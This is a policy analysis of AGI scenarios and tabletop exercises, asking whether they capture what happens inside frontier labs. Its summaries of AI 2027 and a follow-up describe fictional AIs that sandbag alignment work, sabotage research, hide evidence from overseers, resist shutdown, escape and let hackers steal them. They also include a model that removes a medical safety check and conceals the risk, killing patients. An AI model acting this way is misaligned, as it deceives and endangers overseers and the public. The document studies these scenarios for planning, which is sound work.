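# Frontier-lab internal dynamics as a missing variable in national-security AGI scenarios

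## What are AGI scenarios, and what goes on inside a frontier lab?

An AGI scenario describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what might follow. AGI here means AI that can do any intellectual task humans can, a definition close to the one in *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter from the American policy research organisation RAND. The companies nearest to building AGI are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

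Scenario authors define AGI differently. RAND Europe (2025), writing with the Centre for Future Generations, defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* includes both human-level and superhuman cognition. A system could therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another, so two officials who agree on what it can do may still disagree about whether AGI exists.

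### What a scenario is for

Most policy scenarios are tools for testing plans. The UK's Government Office for Science, which runs foresight work for government departments, says in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that scenarios "are not plans or predictions of the future". Planners usually publish several contrasting scenarios together, as a scenario set, so that a department can test the same policy against each one.

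To make a set, planners first list the forces that could change their field and rate each for importance and certainty. The forces that are both important and uncertain become axes, each running from one extreme outcome to its opposite. Each scenario is a story based on one combination of positions on the axes. The office's staff used a version of this method in 2023 for the set that became *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Five axes with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 revision has six axes, including how fast AI improves, how far a few companies and nations dominate its development, and how much countries cooperate. All five scenarios leave out British government policy so that departments could test their own policies against them.

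The test can take as little as 90 minutes. Each group of officials takes one scenario, assumes it has come true, and decides whether a given policy would be robust, redundant, or in need of modification. The organisers collect the verdicts in a table of policies against scenarios. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead. One that works in only some becomes a contingency plan or goes back for changes. If the planners never list a force, or assume it turns out the same way in every scenario, no group is prompted to consider how the policy would fare if that force turned out differently.

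A tabletop exercise has people act inside a scenario. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, defines it as a "facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario" in an informal setting. The facilitator describes an opening situation and then feeds in updates, as intelligence reports would arrive in a real crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's exercises on AGI, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting. The players work out what the crisis means for the United States, weigh courses of action that their staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the President. A session lasts two hours, according to Rich Girven, whose RAND team ran 52 of them in a year, using nine scenarios.

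### Who writes them, and for whom

Security scenarios are those written for people who make decisions about defence, intelligence or foreign policy. Their writers mostly work at think tanks and have backgrounds in strategy or international relations. RAND set up its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI on its own initiative and funds it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, and in 2025 RAND also published eight scenarios on how AGI could alter the world order. CNAS writes for American and allied policymakers about competition between the United States and China. Governments commission scenarios too. The UK's Government Office for Science produced a set with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department, but intended it for every part of government,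 not only the security services.

Safety scenarios come from forecasters who worry mainly that humans could lose control of advanced AI, or that a few people could use it to seize power. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, and several of his colleagues specialize in forecasting. Most of the group's money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one large individual donor. It writes for policymakers, AI companies, safety researchers and the general public. By its own count, the website for its first scenario, *AI 2027*, had about a million visitors within months of publication. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional lab and state their goal as "predictive accuracy", which differs from the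 aim of the planners' sets. But Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the story is only one of many possible futures, the one he and his co-authors thought most likely. Like the planners, the AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises.

### From experiment to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does what its makers want. A new model normally goes through five steps before its public release, and the number of outsiders who know about it grows unevenly along the way.

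Work begins with experiments on small models. Researchers try changes to the network's design, data or training method and keep those that help. Labs guard the results closely, because a better method gives a better model for the same money. Outsiders learn of this work when the lab chooses to publish it or when researchers take what they know to a rival. A company that rents the lab its machines may see how heavily the lab is using them, but it can learn little from that about what the experiments have found.

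The lab then commits to one design and begins the large training run, which typically takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The network first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. Staff then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks such as writing software. Chip makers, builders and electricity companies know roughly how large the data centre is, and journalists often find out. Normally, only people inside the company know when a particular run starts and how good the resulting model is.

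Testing follows training and partly overlaps with it. Staff measure what the model can do, check whether it obeys its instructions, and look for dangerous abilities such as hacking or knowledge useful for making weapons. Some labs also give an early version to outside testers, such as specialist organisations or government institutes. These testers are often the first outside the company to learn what the new model can do, but confidentiality agreements usually limit what they can tell others. Everyone else waits for the test results the lab publishes when it releases the model.

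Next, the lab's own staff start using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Employees may have the model write code, analyse experiments or prepare data for its successor. They may also use a version that the public never gets, such as the "helpful-only" models that labs keep for research, which comply with any request, including ones a public model would refuse. An internal model can also have wider permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions access to the company's private code and the ability to launch training runs.

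Very few outsiders normally know about this step. Kwon and Casper point out that people outside the company can learn about a public product from user complaints, academic tests and news reports. Internal use produces none of these, so the outside world depends on what the company chooses to disclose. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, partly changes this by requiring the developers it covers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Only a few state officials see these summaries, which don't include the underlying test data.

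Before a general launch, a lab may give limited access to selected customers, research groups or public agencies. They usually use the model over the internet through an interface that the lab controls, without holding a copy of its weights. Staff at perhaps dozens of organisations then know from experience what the model can do. Many of them have promised not to talk about it, but a secret is harder to keep when so many people know it, and rivals and reporters often hear something.

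On public release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. Some companies also publish the weights so that others can run it on their own machines. Ordinary users, competitors and most governments get direct access for the first time, all at once.

The sequence is less tidy in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that "finishes training" is already something of a misnomer, because labs keep updating models with new data and fixing weaknesses. Staff may start using a model before testing ends. Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, found it unclear whether labs assessed models for internal use in the same way as models for release. A company can also stop before release and keep a model internal permanently. The release gap is the difference between the best model in use inside a lab and the best one available to the public, measured either in capability or in months of progress.

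### The four lab factors

Safety forecasters give most weight to four features of life inside a lab.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, including designing, coding and running experiments and judging the results. Each improvement in the AI systems helps with the next. The usual measure is the research speed-up, which compares progress with and without AI help over the same calendar time. If a lab uses AI to do in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half, its speed-up is 1.5.

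Internal deployment is any use of a model within the company that made it, even if the company never releases it. Employees may use a new model for months while the public still has the older one, so someone who saw only the public model would misjudge what the company can build.

Labs never have as much computing power as their staff would like. Compute allocation is how a lab divides what it has among research, training, safety work and serving customers. A chip answering customers' questions brings in money now, but it cannot also be running experiments that could improve future models.

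The last factor is decisions by small groups of lab staff. A few executives and senior researchers may decide when a training run starts, whether test results are good enough for employees to begin using a model, and whether to tell a government about it. People outside the group may learn of these decisions only once they are being carried out.

All four factors have their effect mainly before public release, when outsiders see least. The question is whether security scenarios omit these factors, and whether including them would change the advice a government receives. Reading the scenarios can answer the first part, but the second depends on the plan being tested. A plan for responding to a Chinese AGI programme might work regardless of how an American lab had reached AGI, or it might fail because officials learned of the American model six months after the lab's staff had begun to use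 it.

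## What do AI-safety forecasters expect to happen inside the lab?

Safety forecasters expect the decisive events to happen inside one company or a handful, while most people are still using older models. They reason that each new AI will speed up the research that produces the next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought labs could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI able to do research, and these could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He also expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

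*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows the same loop month by month inside a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The scenario's readers include US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### How the speed-up works

The forecasters measure the research speed-up on algorithms alone, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. They estimate that algorithms supply about half of normal AI progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. Computing power keeps growing at its usual pace however good the AI researchers become, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes total progress only about 5.5 times as fast (½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5).

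Large gains in coding also lead to much smaller gains in research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, split research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coder, works 30 times faster and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. It might get the coding done about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate that research overall would go 5 times faster, though the scenario itself uses a factor of 4.

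The forecasters date the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach each one without AI help, then shortening that time to account for AI speeding up the research. Humans alone would probably take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do everything the best human AI researcher does. The forecasters' simulation cuts this to about four months, with research running 5 times faster at the start of that period and 25 times faster at the end. The speed-up reaches 250 times with an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 times with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

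### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain builds four generations of model before the story divides into two endings.

| Model | In use inside from | Research speed-up | Who has access | Best OpenBrain model on public sale | What the White House knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5× in early 2026, 2× by January 2027 | Staff, then anyone from early 2026 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 | The company's assurance that the model will refuse malicious requests |
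| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3× | OpenBrain staff; China after a theft in February | Agent-1 | A few dozen officials know in January; a formal presentation follows in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4× in March, 10× in June, 25× in August | OpenBrain staff; close allies get limited access in August | Agent-1 until July, then Agent-3-mini | The President has seen an early version by May |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50× | OpenBrain staff | Agent-3-mini | The story describes no briefing before a leak in October |

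OpenBrain releases Agent-1 because rivals have caught up with its previous public model, but it keeps Agent-2 in-house. The safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Executives give this danger as their reason for not releasing it, though they also want to concentrate on their own research. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies inside the company.

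In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, because its leaders know that the executive branch could stop them and might find out anyway. The officials care most about hacking. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and the President puts off deciding whether to nationalise the company. Then China steals Agent-2's weights. To prevent another theft, the government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and later requires clearances for everyone working on the models. The company fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

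In this scenario, the White House hears about the important models early but doesn't understand their significance. A speed-up of two or three times was easy to dismiss as, in the scenario's words, "the equivalent of hiring good personal assistants". The White House doesn't grasp that AIs are doing most of the research until August, when the speed-up is 25 times. The President then asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and found them fully obedient, not knowing that they aren't.

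In AI 2027, America's allies are worse off. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as use outside the company, so the British government isn't told about Agent-2 or Agent-3. In August the White House gives America's closest intelligence partners some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, mainly to win their goodwill in case of a conflict.

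In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not announce AGI until July, when it also releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3, to the public. It is responding to other American companies, which have released AIs approaching the coder OpenBrain had in January and are lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down. Outside testers get Agent-3-mini one week before the launch. If algorithmic progress stayed at least four times as fast as the old human pace through April and May, the six months from January to July contain more than two years of progress at that pace. A six-month delay was tolerable when people did the research, but here it leaves the public unaware of most of what has happened.

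### Where the computing power goes

OpenBrain's computing power grows enormously over the story, and its leaders divide it differently as the AIs take over the research. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects this split for whichever company leads, starting from estimates for OpenAI in 2024. The figures below are percentages of the company's total computing power, and the last column applies to the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

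| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The share of compute for experiments grows most because a company that can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers has more ideas than it has chips to test them on. Adding more AI researchers would only take chips away from experiments, so the researchers' share stops at 6%.

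The share of the company's computing power that serves customers shrinks, but the amount grows from the equivalent of about 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027, because the company's total grows from 250,000 to 15 million. A government watching sales would see a fast-growing business and could easily miss that most of the added computing power was going into research.

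Dean expects safety work to get little of the company's compute. He assigns alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, 5% of the internal workloads in 2024 and 3% in 2027. The internal workloads (the second, third and fourth rows of the table) add up to 63% of the total in late 2027, so alignment gets just under 2% of the company's compute.

### The vote on Agent-4

Agent-4 is misaligned, which means its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. AI 2027 attributes this to Agent-4's training, which rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check for honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 does most of what its managers ask, but it also quietly sabotages the research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

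Three kinds of evidence suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to some copies improves their alignment work, which would be strange unless Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes, which researchers train to recognise patterns inside a neural network, keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. When the safety team builds models with hostile goals on purpose, it finds that its methods cannot reliably detect or remove those goals. But the probes also give false alarms, and the purposely hostile models show only what could be happening in Agent-4.

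In September the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, causing an outcry. The White House then expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees.

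The committee has to decide whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The worried researchers warn that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed.

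The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. If it has ten members, two changed votes would account for the difference. The story doesn't give individual votes. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project says the company leaders and senior defence officials making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee votes to continue, staff make a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys the new model internally in November. Agent-5 keeps the committee from seeing any evidence that would alarm it. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and most of those with access use it for hours a day. December is probably the last month in which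 humans could have kept control. In 2030 the AI uses a biological weapon to kill almost everyone.

In the AI Futures Project ending that follows a vote to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies about the same work, and the copies tell contradictory lies, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that staff can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

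The delay erases OpenBrain's lead. To protect the project, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to sell OpenBrain most of the computing power of the five trailing American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Its researchers develop an aligned successor, and the United States eventually makes a deal with China. A committee of executives and officials ends up in control, and a few of its members have fantasised about taking over the world.

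OpenBrain never sells Agent-4 in either ending of *AI 2027*, so a government that waited for a product launch would have missed the decision about whether to keep using it. The US government in the scenario gets seats on the committee that makes this decision only because someone leaks a memo.

Lifland explained the two endings in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He and his colleagues thought the race ending more likely, but they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a slowdown that would work even if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between governments. The happy ending therefore depends on alignment being solvable quickly.

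They don't recommend it. Their 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of both works, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

### Three companies a month apart

By early 2026 several real companies were close to the lead, and a single dominant lab looked less likely. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. It keeps the 2027 dates so that readers can compare the two scenarios.

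In May, executives at these companies argue about whether to release their best models. Those against say that the engineers need more time to fix faults, and that serving an expensive model to customers wastes computing power that research could use. Those in favour say that the first company to sell will attract the customers and investors, and that without the money they can't keep building data centres. Those in favour win. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could hold back its best models for half a year, but in this scenario rivals are a month behind, and a lab that waited would risk losing the income that pays for its research.

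The companies release agents that can automate much of software engineering and other remote jobs, and unemployment rises. Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicines. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's logs show that the model recognised the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers.

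Congress responds by requiring labs to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for national-security testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government already has experience with a dangerous model and has staff in oversight positions. It orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other, and the President has Agent-4 shut down. By then Agent-4 has deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself.

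Steven, who wrote the scenario, identifies three effects of close rivalry: companies become less willing to slow down for safety, they sell powerful models earlier, and the world gets a wider variety of models. Earlier sales help in his story because the public and the government see the danger sooner. But he also assumed a more competent government and a slightly easier alignment problem than in *AI 2027*, and he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, so the better outcome can't be attributed to rivalry alone. The scenario is still useful to planners as a case in which a government learns about advanced AI from models on sale before any leak.

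### Which steps have evidence behind them

The best-supported numbers are the forecasts of the world's chip supply and of who will own and use it. Dean bases these on public figures for production and spending, and calls them uncertain but informed. He calls his estimate of how the company divides its computing power "a best guess not an informed forecast", so the exact percentages should carry little weight, though the reason for the shift towards experiments is easier to defend.

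The forecast date for automating coding is also based on data. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend continues, AI will be able to do work that takes a skilled human years by March 2027, but nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. Even at publication, 2027 was only the authors' most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

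The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group had lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. Later progress depends on this early speed-up, so a modest change in it shifts everything that follows. The group's more recent forecasts have moved back towards earlier dates.

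There is much less evidence about the stages after coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 that their takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and their ranges are wide. They estimate that humans alone would need 95 years for the last step to superintelligence, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The story puts superintelligence in December 2027, which is earlier than their median but well within the range.

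Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained reasoning the team had already used. The agreement between the story and the forecasts is therefore weak evidence for either.

Critics of the fast takeoff focus on experiments. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is named after a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If coding filled half of a researcher's schedule, doing it instantly would only double the pace. One reply in the essay is that better researchers also waste fewer experiments. This reply rests on a guess that the median employee at an AI company is ten times worse at using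 computing power than the best one. An AI ahead of the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 100 times better than that employee.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more readable, gives a similar answer in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He points out that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. This shows that researchers can get more from each chip, but not that they could do so 50 times as fast with only a normal increase in chips, because the researchers who made those gains had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments.

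Agent-4's hostility in "AI 2027" is a guess in a field with little agreement. The story uses one of several hypotheses its team wrote out about what goals an advanced AI might have, and Lifland recalled giving that one a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The plot also depends on AIs reasoning in streams of numbers they pass back to themselves instead of in readable English. To the team's knowledge, no leading lab had done this in its frontier models as of April 2025. "AI 2027" concedes that if AI kept reasoning mostly in honest English, staff would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

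The political events in AI 2027 are storytelling, because its supplements forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security but don't model the President's decisions, the whistleblower or the vote. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These make the officials' behaviour more believable, but they don't show how likely a 6–4 vote is.

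Kokotajlo has conceded one fault in the slowdown ending. He wrote in a comment on the rivalry scenario that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies when the humans decide to shut ...", and he now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. In the later story, it escapes before the order comes and then offers itself to dozens of governments. A plan that relies on ordering a lab to switch off a dangerous model would also need testing against the possibility that the model resists or escapes.

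## What do national-security scenario sets say about the labs?

Security scenarios usually begin later than *AI 2027* does. By the time the first official sits down at the table, somebody already has AGI, or a disaster involving AI is already under way. A late start doesn't prove that the writers left the lab out, because they can refer back to earlier events or make them the cause of the crisis. Five grades help to tell these cases apart:

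- Absent: the factor plays no part in the scenario, and the story would work however the factor had turned out.
- Assumed: the story depends on the factor, but the writers skip over it.
- Mentioned: the writers name the factor, but the story would go the same way without it.
- Causal: the factor changes what happens. The committee's vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is causal, because the two endings follow from it.
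- Playable: someone taking part in an exercise can act on the factor, for example by requiring a lab to report a new model before its staff start using it.

The grades are interpretations of the texts, not a standard scale, and none of the scenario writers uses them. Another reader could reasonably move some grades up or down a step. A written scenario can be graded "causal" at most, because nobody plays it.

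### What the planners chose to vary

Planners build a scenario set around the forces they think matter most, so the first thing to check is whether its axes include the lab. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report for American policymakers, crossed two axes to get eight scenarios. One axis is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several compete closely. The other is who gains power as a result.

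| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the scenario called The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals. The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident that leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both quietly evade it. In The New '90s, American companies reach AGI in close partnership with their government, which decides to control development directly. In The AGI Coup, AIs built by a few companies escape human control and come to dominate world politics. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China is so worried about America's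 lead that it might threaten Taiwan.

Pavel and colleagues drafted a shorter list of futures from published research, tried it on 26 experts in AI and geopolitics, and revised it into the final eight. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. Two of their interview questions came close to the subject of the labs. They asked what would follow if private companies led AI development and the US government struggled to understand or influence it, and what would follow if the government took over, for instance by nationalising the computers needed for training. In their conclusion, they listed the relationship between states and private industry among the six factors that shaped the outcomes, but they didn't make it an axis.

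Pavel and colleagues also warn that, because most of the interviewees were AI experts, the scenarios may lean towards the technical side of AI, and any "blind spots in what experts considered important" may have carried over. The technical questions in the scenarios are mostly about how expensive AGI will be to build, how easily it will spread and whether anyone can control it, with much less attention to how a lab goes about building it.

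The Canadian government helped produce a scenario set with different axes. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives.

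The workshop's scenarios depend on three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. Growth can follow five paths to 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota call stall, plateau, fast, accelerating and exponential. The accelerating path reaches AGI by 2030, and the exponential path reaches superintelligence. Of the five scenarios, AI stalls at about its current level in one and advances but falls short of AGI in another. The other three have superintelligence, controlled by several actors in one, by a single actor in another, and by nobody in the third.

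When the UK's Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios for publication in June 2026, its staff reviewed the five original uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and decided that they still captured the main questions. The staff split labour displacement from adoption to make a sixth, moved constraints on AI progress under capability, and changed some names, such as safety to security.

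In the meantime, according to METR measurements the office quotes, the length of software task a leading model could complete about half the time had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But none of the six revised axes describes what happens inside a lab. The closest one covers how concentrated frontier development will be across companies and nations.

The office sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI improves. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In Take-Off, progress speeds up sharply, and AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Misaligned systems pose severe risks in this scenario, and many people lose their jobs. The office focused on outcomes in 2030 because descriptions of individual models could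 soon be out of date. This keeps the scenarios relevant for longer, but they give less attention to the months when a lab has a new model and the public doesn't.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, starts later than any of these. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, so he can discuss American and Chinese power without judging whether or when it will arrive. He first defines AGI and assesses how it could emerge, then works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He also describes five ways AGI could shift power between them, through economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and effects on domestic politics.

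The phases describe what countries have. If an American company built AGI, the United States would presumably enter the third phase at once, but the President might not yet know about the system or have any way to use it. Stokes says that a country would have to apply AGI before gaining any power from it, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. But before the government could apply the system, the company would have to give it access.

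The RAND, Canadian and British scenario sets all vary the number of developers or how concentrated development is. That matters for proliferation and for arms control, because three parties can reach an agreement more easily than thirty. But counting developers treats each one as a single actor and doesn't specify what its staff are doing.

### What the players face

RAND's "Day After" exercises have officials role-play a crisis. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss it. The scenario then jumps forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the process repeats. Notetakers record which judgments the players found hard and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. In some sessions, the players also ask what someone could have done earlier to prevent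 the crisis.

The exercises are set 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players assume technology and geopolitics haven't changed significantly, apart from what the scenario specifies. This makes it easier to run a short session with unprepared players, but it also excludes any research speed-up that the scenario's writers haven't added. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in eight months.

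Of these exercises, Two Moonshots comes closest to depicting a lab. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

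The players therefore had to decide whether to believe the company. They also debated what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. Some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. According to Girven, recurring themes across the six runs included the need for credible ways to verify technical claims and for a framework for dealing with frontier labs.

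Robot Insurgency begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories.

Smith and colleagues ran this exercise four times in 2025. Across the four runs, current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The players struggled most with working out who had launched the attack. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese action near Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They wanted to be able to identify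 the agents' origin or owner and to tell whether the attack was an accident.

Many players pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with labs to analyse the agents quickly. Some added that the labs might have more advanced capabilities than the government. Other ideas were secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure, and ways to counterattack, ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All of these would help the government after the agents had escaped, but not in learning beforehand that a company was about to lose control of them.

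RAND has run other exercises about misuse of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players struggled with whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Restricting models would affect the labs directly, but surveillance would work the same way whichever lab's model had designed the virus.

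Shamir, van Soest and colleagues also used this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in an AI-related crisis (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

### The grades

The table applies the five grades to the scenario sets and exercises. The grades for RAND's eight scenarios and for Robot Insurgency are based on the full reports. The others are based on summaries and opening chapters, which can show that a factor is present but not that it is missing, so those rows have either a minimum grade or a dash for no grade.

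| Set or exercise | AI research automation | Internal deployment | Compute allocation | Small groups of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, eight scenarios | Causal in The AGI Coup, absent elsewhere | Assumed in The AGI Coup, absent elsewhere | Absent | Assumed in The AGI Coup, absent elsewhere |
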